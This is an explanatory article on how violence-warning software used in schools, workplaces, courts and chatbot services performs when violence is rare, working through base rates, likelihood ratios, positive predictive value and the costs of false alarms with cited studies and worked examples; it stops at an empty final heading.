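# How well AI systems predict rare violence from behaviour, and what their false alarms cost

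## What do these systems claim to predict, and from what?

Violence-warning software reads a record of what people say or do and raises an alert when something in it points to a fight, an assault or a killing. The record may be a pupil's messages, a camera feed, the sound in a corridor, a file of past arrests or a conversation with a chatbot. Schools, employers, hospitals, courts, police forces and chatbot companies use such software. Some of it simply adds up points for a defendant's past convictions. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from many examples that people have labelled. How far anyone should trust an alert depends on what the software is said to predict, what information it uses, and how often that kind of violence happens.

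### From a typed question to an arrest

In 2025 a 13-year-old at a middle school in DeLand, Florida, typed "How to kill my friend in the middle of class" into ChatGPT on a school laptop. According to Euronews' *Florida teenager arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill his friend* (2025), monitoring software from Gaggle immediately alerted the police officer assigned to the campus. The officer found the boy, and police arrested him and took him to the local jail. The boy said he had been joking with his friend.

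The input was one typed sentence, and it is not fully clear how Gaggle saw it. In its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, a set of answers for schools and families, the company says both that it does not monitor web browsers and that it monitors web activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome.

The system then scores each item. Gaggle (2021) told three US senators that it combines keywords with machine learning. Its staff had labelled about 45 million items as either concerning or not relevant, and the company trained its models on those labels and tested them on 25 million more items. A model of this kind typically scores each new item by how closely it resembles those labelled concerning, and the system raises an alert if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Euronews reports neither the score nor the threshold for the DeLand message. The labels record what Gaggle's staff found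 worrying, not what the students went on to do, so a high score means that reviewers would probably want to see the item but doesn't show that the student will probably hurt someone.

Gaggle says a human reviewer then reads the text around each flagged item and either discards the item or passes it to a second reviewer, who decides how urgent it is. The company emails the school district about a worrying but non-urgent item and phones about an apparent immediate threat. It says it contacts the police itself only when a child's life seems to be in imminent danger and three attempts to reach the district's contacts have failed. But districts choose those contacts, and in DeLand the alert went straight to a police officer. If he was the contact on file, Gaggle's ordinary procedure sent the alert to the police first.

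Gaggle says that about 0.0036% of cases became "incidents" in the 2020–21 school year, and that it called the police in about 0.41% of incidents. It also says it analyses about 10 billion items in a school year. If the percentages apply to that total, there were roughly 360,000 incidents and 1,500 police calls.

### What the systems read

Text is the easiest data to collect. Gaggle scans school email, documents and chat. *Beyond the Classroom*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, describes the company's list of blocked words, which covers profanity as well as violence, and reports that the scanning extends to a pupil's own device once the pupil logs in to a school account. Lightspeed Systems, a competitor, scans browsing on school-owned devices. One of its executives told Igbonoba (2025), in *AI in School Security*, that the product weighs the context of a student's actions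 because keyword scanning would produce too many false positives. An earlier product, Social Sentinel, searched public social media posts by adults as well as pupils. Herold (2019) reports that it sent a Texas school district an alert about a comic book artist who had written "I would die for you" to her cats. Employers can buy similar scanning for workplace chat from companies such as Aware.

Video systems use cameras that schools already own. VOLT AI says its software recognises fights, firearms and medical emergencies. A human reviewer at the company watches a few seconds of footage from before and after the flagged moment, then decides whether to alert the school or the police. Omnilert sells gun detection that works the same way, except that a school may choose to check the alerts itself. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* cites a May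 2026 survey in which roughly a quarter of US districts used AI camera monitoring to flag weapons or physical altercations.

Systems that use microphones are a smaller market. The Dutch company Sound Intelligence sells an "aggression detector" that analyses voices for strain and anger. The company promises that staff can step in before anyone becomes physically violent.

Courts and police forces use systems that work from records. In the United States, judges see scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS, two tools that sort defendants into risk categories before trial, partly by counting events such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) reports that such tools assess over a million defendants a year. For some years, Chicago's police scored people on their chance of being involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim. Health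 services use similar tools, such as OxMIV, an Oxford tool that estimates a psychiatric patient's chance of committing a violent offence within a year.

Finally, chatbot companies have their users' conversations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police.

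### Detecting, reading and forecasting

Sales material tends to describe all of this as prevention. Underneath are three quite different jobs.

VOLT's fight alerts detect violence under way, and anyone who watches the clip can say whether the software was right. Gun detection belongs in the same category, even though nobody has fired yet, because the software recognises an object in plain view. It can't detect a gun in a backpack. David Wrzesinski, safety director of a Texas district that bought VOLT, told Igbonoba that spotting a weapon in someone's hand at the edge of the campus would let staff act before any shots were fired. That may well be true, and it would be very valuable. Microphones are a borderline case, because shouting is audible but the claim that a blow will follow is a forecast, if only over the next minute.

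Gaggle, Lightspeed, Social Sentinel and OpenAI's reviewers mainly try to spot written threats. The difficulty is telling whether the writer means them. One of Gaggle's reviewers has said that when reviewers can't see a face or hear a voice, jokes can look like threats and cries for help can sound sarcastic.

Software that looks for announced plans will miss some attackers however much it improves, because some announce nothing. In *Trends and Recommendations*, Densley and Peterson (2026) examined 35 active-shooter attacks at US schools between 2000 and 2025 and found that the attackers had leaked their plans beforehand in 19. Nine did so online, seven in writing and five in person, with some overlap. So even software that scanned every post and every page without error could have found an announced plan in at most 16 of the 35 cases, and a scanner confined to school accounts in fewer. These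 counts come from public records, so they could be somewhat higher if some leaks went unnoticed. In 26 of the 35 cases, the attackers showed at least one documented warning sign, most often growing aggression or a fascination with weapons. But plenty of teenagers who never attack anyone show them too, and a system that flags those signs is forecasting violence instead of detecting threats.

PSA, COMPAS, OxMIV and the Chicago scores forecast violence that nobody has announced and that the person's file does not mention. The claim is only that people with similar files have gone on to be violent more often than others or, for the court tools, that police have arrested them for violence more often.

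Sellers blur these distinctions, which makes their figures hard to interpret. Gaggle told the senators that in one year it had alerted schools more than 235,000 times to children whose messages suggested that they were considering suicide or violence against others. That total combines self-harm with harm to others, and "suggested" can cover anything from an explicit plan to a gloomy poem. The total therefore doesn't show how many threats of violence Gaggle found or how many of them were real.

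### How common the violence is

Fights are common in schools. *New Schools Data Examine Violent Incidents, Bullying, Drug Possession, 'Restorative' Practices* (2024), a release from the US government's National Center for Education Statistics, reports about 857,500 violent incidents, including threats of attack, in public schools in 2021–22, with at least one in 67% of schools. According to the Office for Victims of Crime's *Report on Indicators of School Crime and Safety*, 6% of students in grades 9–12 had been in a fight on school property in the 12 months before a 2021 survey. That was half the share a decade earlier, though the pandemic had kept many students at home for part of those 12 months. The share is higher when fights outside school are included. In a 2025 survey by the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction (2026), 16.4% of the state's high school students reported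 being in a fight, whether in or out of school.

The measured rate of workplace violence depends heavily on what one counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) reports 78,340 injuries from violent acts in private industry over 2023 and 2024 that were serious enough to require days off work or a change of duties. That is 3.7 a year for every 10,000 full-time workers. A federal survey covering all violent crime at work, with or without injury, found a rate of 8.0 per 1,000 workers a year for 2015–19, about twenty times the injury rate, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Workplace violence has killed 18,000 over 27 years*. The risk also varies widely by industry. In 2021–22, the injury rate in health care was nearly five times the average for private industry (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024).

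Assaults killed 470 people at work in the United States in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Assault at Work*. For targeted attacks, meaning planned violence against chosen people or a chosen place, the closest count for schools is Densley and Peterson's 35 active-shooter incidents, which excludes gang violence, domestic disputes and other shootings that only happened to take place on school grounds. A federal report counts 50 active-shooter incidents at schools between 2000 and 2022, according to Spaces4Learning's *NCES Releases Report on Crime, Safety in Schools* (2024). Both counts come to one or two a year, in a country with about 55 million schoolchildren.

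The table puts these events on one scale. The figures in the last two rows are the counts above divided by about 160 million workers and 55 million pupils.

| Event (United States) | Approximate yearly rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| High school students in a fight on school property (2021) | 6,000 |
| Violent crimes against workers, by survey (2015–19) | 800 |
| Work injuries from violence, private industry (2023–24) | 37 |
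| Workers killed by assault (2024) | 0.3 |
| Active-shooter attacks per 100,000 pupils (2000–2025) | 0.0025 |

The rate falls by a factor of more than two million from the top row to the bottom. Decent performance on the first row is no evidence of performance on the last, and a seller who offers "violence detection" without saying which row they mean has left out the most important number. Evaluations of tools used in court can also blur this difference. Pollanen notes that 20–30% of defendants are re-arrested for something before trial but only 2–5% for a violent felony, and that many published evaluations report how well a tool predicts the more common outcome.

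### The measures, with 1,000 people

Suppose a system scores 1,000 people, 20 of whom will commit a violent act in the coming year. These figures are invented, but they fall within the ranges Pollanen gives for courtroom tools.

| | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 98 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 882 | 892 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of people who will in fact be violent, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. For software that analyses messages or video, the unit would be a message or a stretch of footage instead of a person, and the base rate would usually be far lower.

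**Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. The **likelihood ratio** is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 5. This means the system is five times as likely to flag a person who will be violent as a person who will not.

The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 10 of 108, or about 9%. Unlike the measures above, it shows the officer or the head teacher how likely a particular alert is to be right. People often confuse it with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless people who get flagged. That rate is only 10% here, even though 91% of flagged people are harmless, and the gap between the two percentages widens as the violence gets rarer.

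Accuracy, which brochures often quote, is a misleading measure here. The system classifies 892 people in 1,000 correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would classify about 980 correctly.

The table holds for only one threshold. If the operator lowers it, the system might flag 16 of the 20 and 294 of the 980, which raises sensitivity to 80% but drops PPV to about 5%. To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers use the **AUC**. There are 19,600 ways to pair one of the 20 with one of the 980, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the violent person has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A system that could produce the results above at both thresholds would have an AUC of about 0.8. Many developers would be happy to report that figure, but more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong at either threshold.

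### Non-issues and false alarms

A **false alarm**, or false positive, is an alert about a person or scene where no violence was happening or would have followed. Schools and companies rarely know how many false alarms occur, but they can count **non-issues**, which are alerts that staff judged to need no action. That count can easily differ from the number of false alarms.

In the DeLand arrest, for example, the police acted, so nobody would file the alert as a non-issue. But if the boy was joking, as he said, it was still a false alarm. Once an officer has led a pupil out of the building, nobody can observe what the pupil would have done otherwise. Staff can also make the opposite mistake, by closing an alert as harmless when the threat was real.

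The number of non-issues also depends on how each district handles flagged content. Gaggle's guide for schools sorts violent content into finished schoolwork, threats with no sign of being imminent, and imminent threats. A busy district may follow up only the imminent threats, while its neighbour calls in every pupil. Gaggle uses "false positive" for items that its first reviewer discards before any school hears of them. This is also a staff judgement, so it cannot show for certain whether the child posed a threat. The non-issue share probably understates false alarms, because violence is so rare that staff will reasonably look into many messages that would never have led to it.

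## How often can an alarm be right when the violence is rare?

The system in the 1,000-person example was five times as likely to flag a violent person as a harmless one, yet only 10 of its 108 alerts were correct. The same calculation works for any system and requires only the base rate and the likelihood ratio.

### The arithmetic

Call the base rate p, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate q. Of N people, Np will be violent, and the system flags a share s of them. The other N(1 − p) are harmless, and the system flags a share q of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

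PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)q)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simpler in odds. A base rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Dividing the correct alerts by the false ones gives ps / ((1 − p)q). That is p/(1 − p), the odds before the alert, multiplied by s/q, the likelihood ratio:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

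In the example, multiplying the odds of 1 to 49 by the likelihood ratio of 5 gives odds of 5 to 49. So 5 in every 54 alerts, or 9%, are correct, as before.

The rule also works backwards, from the PPV someone wants to the system they would need. Pollanen derives this requirement for courtroom tools and calls it the "likelihood ratio wall". If a share a of the alerts should be correct, the odds after the alert must be at least a/(1 − a), and so

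likelihood ratio ≥ a(1 − p) / ((1 − a)p)

The table gives some of the values that Pollanen works out.

| Base rate | Ratio needed for a PPV of 25% | For 50% | For 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

If 3% of people are violent, a system must be about 32 times as likely to flag a violent person as a harmless one for half of its alerts to be right. At a base rate of one in a million, it must be 999,999 times as likely. These ratios depend only on the base rate, so they are the same for a points checklist, a neural network and an experienced detective.

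Better sensitivity does little to make alerts more reliable when violence is rare. If a system already catches half of the violent people, catching all of them would at best double the odds that an alert is correct. Any further gain has to come from a lower false-positive rate. For half of the alerts to be correct, that rate can be no higher than roughly the base rate of violence. A seller who promises to catch 99% of threats has given the sensitivity but not the false-positive rate, which matters more.

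### Fifty million students and two hundred cameras

Suppose a country has 50 million students, 50 of whom will attack their school, and a test flags 99% of the future attackers and 1% of everyone else. Both assumptions are generous, because US counts come to one or two attacks a year and no instrument described below performs nearly as well as this test.

The test flags 49 or 50 of the 50 future attackers and 1% of the other 49,999,950 students, which is about 500,000 people, so roughly one alert in 10,000 is correct. The odds form gives the same result, since multiplying odds of 1 to 999,999 by 99 gives about 1 to 10,100. With two future attackers instead of 50, about one alert in 250,000 would be correct.

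A flagged student is about 100 times as likely to attack as a student picked at random, but since the random student's chance is one in a million, the flagged student's is still only one in 10,000. Spread across the more than 130,000 schools in the United States, the alerts would average about four students per school, and in all but about 50 schools every flagged student would be harmless. Education Next's *Predicting the Next School Shooting May Never Be Possible* (2023), by the psychologist Stuart Ritchie, gives a smaller example in which a 99% accurate test, given to 100,000 people including one future shooter, wrongly flags 1,000.

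Fights are far more common than shootings, but the base rate is still very low for cameras that look for fights, because the software judges short clips of video. Suppose a large school has 200 cameras and the software judges each feed in ten-second windows. A seven-hour day has 2,520 windows per camera, or 504,000 in all. If one fight breaks out in view of one camera and fills three windows, the base rate is 3 in 504,000, or one in 168,000.

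If the software caught all three windows and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, it would still raise about 504 false alarms that day, one every 50 seconds. About 0.6% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting false alarms to one a day would require a false-positive rate of about one in 500,000. Even one fight a day is probably too high an estimate for most schools. US public schools recorded 857,500 violent incidents in 2021–22, an average of fewer than ten per school that year, so on most days any fight alert would be false.

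Staff would be interrupted fewer than 504 times a day if false alarms come in runs. A wrestling practice might set off the same camera for ten minutes, and the software could merge those 60 alerts into one. If the average run lasted ten windows, staff would face about 50 separate false alarms a day, which is still a lot for one school.

Even a low error rate also adds up for a person who is scored repeatedly. If a system scores every student daily and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless students each day, a harmless student has about a 16% chance of at least one false alarm over a 180-day school year. This assumes the errors fall at random. If the same habits or slang keep triggering false alarms, fewer students are flagged, but each of them is flagged more often.

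### From psychological tests to school shootings

Psychologists described this problem in the 1950s, decades before companies sold software to predict violence. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits on predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, considered a psychological test efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would.

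That standard is very hard to meet for rare events. In the first example, a principal who assumed that no student would ever attack would be correct for 99.9999% of students. The standard is arguably too hard, because it treats missing an attacker and needlessly questioning a student as equal mistakes, which few people would do.

Meehl and Rosen also complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, so nobody could check whether a test met the standard. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had noticed that colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy. Even if 90% of attackers are angry loners, the share of angry loners who are attackers could easily be one in 100,000.

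Axelsson applied the same argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), with numbers much like those for the school cameras. He imagined a small office network that generates a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. If the detector flags all of those records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that a detector's performance is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

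Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, but a few came close to one in 100,000, including the best of those that search for known signatures of particular attacks. Rates that low may therefore be possible when the target is a fixed pattern, though he doubted that the results would carry over to real networks, and detection fell sharply when the attacks were new. This suggests that a low rate is more achievable for detecting a handgun in plain view, which is closer to a fixed pattern, than for predicting a teenager's intentions.

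Edward Mulvey and Elizabeth Cauffman discussed this problem in schools in their 2001 article *The Inherent Limits of Predicting School Violence*. *Threat assessment as a school violence prevention strategy* reports a similar argument from other researchers, that because more than 99% of schools will have no shooting, a formula would need nearly perfect accuracy just to match a prediction that no school will have one.

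### What existing instruments achieve

The best-documented likelihood ratio for a courtroom tool is for COMPAS. Pollanen calculated it from records that the news organisation ProPublica published on 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave its "high risk" label for violence to 39.6% of the defendants whom police later arrested for a violent offence and to 9.2% of the rest. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 5.8.

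In Broward County, 17.3% of the defendants were re-arrested for violence under a broad definition, and at that base rate a ratio of 4.3 gives a PPV of 47%. For violent felonies before trial, which are much rarer, Pollanen projects a PPV of 18% at a base rate of 5%, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%. These projections assume that COMPAS would separate future violent felons from other defendants exactly as well as it separates the broader group. It might do somewhat better or worse. But at 3% it would need a ratio of 32 for its alerts to be right half the time, and Pollanen puts current tools between about 2 and 6. (Pollanen also argues that heavier policing of a group lowers the best PPV any such tool can reach for it.)

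These base rates come only from defendants whom judges released, so they understate the rate among all defendants if judges detain the most dangerous people. Pollanen accepts this objection but finds that it changes little, because doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% only lowers the required ratio from 32 to about 16.

Tools that psychiatrists and prison staff use have a longer record. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled 73 samples with nearly 25,000 people in 13 countries. Thirty of the samples tested tools for predicting violence. Those tools rated 92% of the people who went on to be violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. The median PPV was still 41%, because the median base rate of violence in these samples was 32%. At a base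 rate of 3%, the same ratio would give a PPV of about 4%, hardly better than the 3% from flagging people at random.

The ratio is that low partly because Fazel and colleagues counted people rated moderate risk as flagged. It also doesn't measure how well the tools identified people at low risk. Of those rated low risk, 91% committed no violence, compared with 68% of everyone in a typical sample. Fazel and colleagues found the tools useful for screening out people at low risk but not good enough to decide alone whether someone should be detained or released. With a median AUC of 0.72, the tools ranked people by risk about as well as the scores doctors use to predict heart disease. But a false alarm about violence can do more harm than an unnecessary heart pill, because it may keep someone in prison.

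A decade later, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), a review that Fazel also co-wrote, found much the same in 50 studies of people discharged from secure hospitals. The pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, and the review rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias. Only nine studies reported sensitivity, PPV or similar measures. Their PPVs for violence ran from 30% to 74%, far higher than the 3% for COMPAS. Even the highest reported sensitivity combined with the lowest false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio of only about 5, so a PPV of 74% is possible only if at least a third of the patients in the sample reoffended violently.

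Machine learning doesn't obviously change this. Berk and Sorenson (2019), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events*, used police forms on 22,449 people reported for violence against a partner. About 5% had a second incident that injured the partner within the same calendar year. A conventional statistical model gave nobody more than a 27% chance of this, so a 50% cut-off would have flagged no one. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to treat a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and tested it on 2,449 people whose records it had not seen. It correctly flagged 67 people and missed 77, and 763 of its 830 alerts (92%) were false.

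The ten-to-one weighting explains much of that, because it pushed the model to flag more cases. But the model caught only 47% of the real cases while flagging 33% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. (The paper gives 47% as the share missed, but its own counts show that it is the share caught.) Software with richer data may well do better, and newer models can find patterns in text that these police forms never recorded. The arithmetic doesn't rule out a high likelihood ratio, but for rare violence a seller needs to demonstrate one many times higher than any these studies found.

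### Recalibration and higher thresholds

Developers can respond to poor results by recalibrating the scores, which means rescaling them so that the predicted risks match the observed rates of violence. If a tool gives people a 60% risk and only 9% of them turn out to be violent, recalibration replaces 60% with 9%. This corrects the stated risk, which is worth doing, but it does not make the alerts more accurate. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged. The 108 people with the highest scores before recalibration still have the highest scores afterwards, and the same 10 of them will be violent.

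Giving the rare cases extra weight during training has a similar limit. Berk and Sorenson point out that doubling the weight of 50 rare events is the same as entering each one twice, which adds no information. Weighting can change how a system trades misses against false alarms, but developers need new evidence, or a better way of using what they have, to better distinguish people who will become violent from those who won't.

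Raising the threshold increases the PPV, but the system then misses more of the people who will be violent. The table uses the same 1,000 people, 20 of whom will be violent, and adds a stricter threshold to the two described earlier.

| Threshold | Violent people flagged (of 20) | Harmless people flagged (of 980) | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 294 | 2.7 | 5% |
| Medium | 10 | 98 | 5 | 9% |
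| High | 4 | 20 | 9.8 | 17% |

The high threshold cuts false alarms from 294 to 20, but it misses 16 of the 20 violent people. Raising the PPV to 50% would take a threshold so high that the system would be almost useless. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.8, the system would catch fewer than 1% of the people who will be violent at that threshold and this base rate. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly flag about 17, wrongly flag another 17 and miss more than 1,980. Pollanen reaches the same conclusion about the PSA, which had an AUC for violence of 0.64 to 0.66 in a study funded by the tool's developer.

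A very high threshold can still make sense when the aim is to help a few people at extreme risk. According to Education Next, the economist Sara Heller and colleagues used Chicago police data to build a model that predicts who will be shot, rather than who will shoot someone. The 0.02% of the population it identified accounted for 1.9% of the victims. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 95, far higher than that of COMPAS, but the model missed 98% of victims at that threshold. Heller and colleagues proposed offering social services to the people it identified, and the misses matter less for that purpose than they would in a system meant to stop shootings.

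### How much a human reviewer helps

Many companies, including VOLT AI and Gaggle, have a person check what the software flags before an alert goes out. The odds rule still applies, with the odds multiplied by the software's likelihood ratio and then by the reviewer's. If a reviewer watches every clip that the school's cameras flag and passes on 95% of the real fights and 2% of the false alarms, the reviewer's likelihood ratio is 47.5. The 504 false alarms a day then fall to about 10, and the share of correct alerts rises from 0.6% to 22%, an improvement that few changes to the software would match.

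The result depends heavily on that 2%, which is easy to measure on the wrong footage. Most school video shows empty corridors or students walking to class, and any reviewer can tell that nobody is fighting. The clips the software flags are harder to judge because they include the play-fights and rough hugs that look most like violence. If the reviewer forwards 20% of those false alarms instead of 2%, about 100 a day get through and the PPV falls to under 3%.

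Multiplying the software's likelihood ratio by a reviewer's ratio on ordinary footage is valid only if the two make their mistakes independently. When both look at the same picture, they probably don't, and a harmless clip that the software wrongly flags is likely to mislead the reviewer more often than other harmless clips do. Measuring the reviewer on clips that the software has already flagged makes the multiplication correct whether or not their mistakes are independent.

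A second reviewer runs into the same problem, because the ten harmless clips that fooled the first are probably the most convincing play-fights of the day. If half of them fool the second reviewer as well, about 35% of the alerts are correct. If the second reviewer also passed on just 2% of the harmless clips they saw, there would be one false alarm every five days, and 93% of the alerts would be correct. Each extra check also loses some real cases. If two reviewers each pass on 95% of the fights they see, about 90% get through both.

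Reviewers help most when they have evidence that the software lacked. For example, a reviewer who watches the seconds before and after a shove may see the students laughing. Reviewers have much less to add when they read the same typed sentence as the software, and they have no footage to check when the software predicts a future attack. In DeLand, the boy said he was joking only after an officer had found him. Even if reviewers could somehow clear 98% of the half-million wrongly flagged students in the first example, about 10,000 false alarms would remain, against 47 true ones.

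Frequent false alarms may also make the reviewer less attentive. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but research on power stations, ships and factories suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts were false. At the imaginary school, more than 99% of the clips are false alarms. A reviewer who has dismissed 170 harmless clips in a row may dismiss the next one too, and the 95% in the calculation would no longer hold.

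### Starting from a threat

Nearly all of these problems come from searching a large population in which almost everybody is harmless. Schools can instead wait until a student makes a threat, or a classmate reports one, and then look closely at that student. Education Next presents this method, known as threat assessment, as a way around the base-rate problem. In the most widely used version, written by Dewey Cornell of the University of Virginia, staff interview the student, the target and any witnesses, and then decide whether the threat is serious. A National Academies volume on lethal school violence similarly found that staff in its case studies could not easily tell high-risk students from others, but judged that uncovering and responding to plans for rampages could be highly effective.

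An alert is much more likely to be right if the test is applied only to students who have made a threat. Suppose that 100,000 of the 50 million students make a threat that reaches the school, including 25 of the 50 future attackers. The 100,000 is invented, but the assumption that half of the attackers say something is close to the 19 in 35 that Densley and Peterson found. One in 4,000 of the students who made a threat would then be a future attacker, which is 250 times the rate among all students. The 99% test would give about 25 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones in this group. About one alert in 40 would be right, compared with one in 10,000 when all students are tested. That may be good enough if the school responds with a conversation and not an arrest.

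Screening a narrower population helps in the same way, even if nobody in it has made a threat. The next table shows how an instrument with COMPAS's likelihood ratio of 4.3 would perform in five groups. The comparison is hypothetical because no single tool would keep the same ratio in all of them.

| Group | Base rate | PPV with a ratio of 4.3 | Ratio needed for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students (first example) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 999,999 |
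| Students who have made a threat (invented) | 1 in 4,000 | 0.1% | 3,999 |
| Defendants, violent felony before trial | 3% | 12% | 32 |
| People reported for partner violence (Berk and Sorenson's test group) | 5.9% | 21% | 16 |
| Offenders and patients (Fazel and colleagues' median) | 32% | 67% | 2.1 |

In the last group, a fairly ordinary instrument's alerts are right two times in three. This is a strong argument for using such tools where violence is already common and against using them on the general population. It also explains how a psychiatrist and a school principal could try the same instrument and form opposite opinions of it.

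Starting from threats misses some attackers. In the example, 25 of the 50 never make a threat that reaches the school, and no later step can find them. A 2002 Secret Service report gives more reason for hope. According to Education Next, it found that in 81% of the school attacks studied, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. But a classmate who knows may not tell anyone, and future attackers may learn to keep quiet.

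Someone also has to find the threat. A frightened classmate who reports one has already narrowed the search, using knowledge of the person that no scanner has. Software that searches every message has to find rare threats among messages that are nearly all harmless. If it wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless items, a rate that only the best of Axelsson's detectors approached, Gaggle's 10 billion items a year would produce about 100,000 false alerts before human review.

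## How can a system be tested when the event almost never happens?

To work out how often an alert is right, you need the system's false-positive rate and its sensitivity, which is the share of planned attacks it would catch. A school can estimate the false-positive rate within weeks because harmless cases are plentiful, but violent cases are so rare that the sensitivity may never be known.

### Ten attacks out of ten

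Suppose a tool flagged all ten attackers before ten school attacks. Its measured sensitivity would be 100%, but a tool that catches only 90% of attackers would still have a 35% chance of flagging all ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

In general, if the true sensitivity is s and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all ten is s¹⁰. Statisticians usually rule out any value of s that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The cut-off is where s¹⁰ = 0.05, so

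s = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

Catching all ten attackers therefore shows, with 95% one-sided confidence, only that the tool catches at least about 74% of attackers. ("One-sided" means that the calculation sets only a lower limit on the catch rate.) If the tool had missed one of the ten, that limit would drop to about 61%.

With n cases instead of ten, the lowest plausible sensitivity is 0.05^(1/n), so the tool could still be missing up to roughly 3/n of attackers. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for that many attacks to occur in the United States if every school had the tool and attacks continued at the rate Densley and Peterson found, 35 in 26 years.

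| Attacks, all caught | Sensitivity is at least | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 4 |
| 10 | 74% | 7 |
| 29 | 90% | 22 |
| 59 | 95% | 44 |
| 299 | 99% | 222 |

If a product were used in 1% of schools, an attack would occur at one of them about once every 75 years. The company would surely replace its software many times before then, so even a long record would mix results from several products. Past attackers may also be a poor guide to the next one. *Sociodemographic and psychological characteristics of school shooters in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that researchers agree there is no single profile of a school shooter.

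The same rule makes the false-positive rate easy to estimate. If software judges 300,000 harmless clips without a false alarm, its false-positive rate is probably below one in 100,000. The imaginary school with 200 cameras produces more clips than that in a day, though a few weeks of footage would be safer because clips from one camera resemble each other. The tester barely needs to know which cases are harmless, because when only one person in a million is dangerous, the share of people the system flags is almost exactly its false-positive rate. Any customer who knows how many people or messages the software scanned and how many it flagged can therefore estimate the rate.

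### Missed cases and successful warnings

When software misses a shooting, the public finds out. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes one such case, at a Nashville high school in January 2025, where the gun never came into view of the cameras running the detection software. But most misses are less public. Nobody hears about a threat that the software didn't flag and the writer later abandoned, or a beating that the victim never mentioned.

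Staff normally read only what the software flags, so the alert log can't show how many threats the software missed. If 40 of the alerts are genuine threats, the sensitivity is 80% when pupils made 50 threats in all, but 10% when they made 400.

Reading a random sample of unflagged messages gives only a rough upper limit on how many threats the system missed. If a reviewer reads 3,000 of them and finds no threats, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 missed threats among 10 million messages. Evaluators can search more efficiently by sampling heavily just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and then adjusting for the heavier sampling. They can also look for misses in records that don't depend on the software, such as discipline files, the nurse's log and tips from classmates.

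Acting on an alert also makes it harder to tell whether the alert was correct. If a counsellor talks to a flagged student and no attack follows, the counsellor may have averted one, or the student may never have been going to hurt anyone. In the earlier example of a test that is 99% accurate, one in 10,000 flagged students was a future attacker. If staff intervened with 10,000 flagged students, 9,999 would attack nobody even if the interventions were useless, compared with all 10,000 if the interventions worked perfectly.

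Intervention can also make a good tool look bad. If every warning led staff to stop a real plot, no warning would be followed by violence, and a critic could count them all as false alarms.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the software to a random half of a group of schools and comparing the two halves. This is quite feasible for fights. But even if half of all US schools got a tool that prevented every attack, researchers would need to see about five attacks, all in the other half, before chance became an unlikely explanation (a useless tool would produce that result one time in 32). At the rate in the table, waiting for those five attacks would take more than seven years, and an imperfect tool would take longer to test.

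### Designs that flatter a tool

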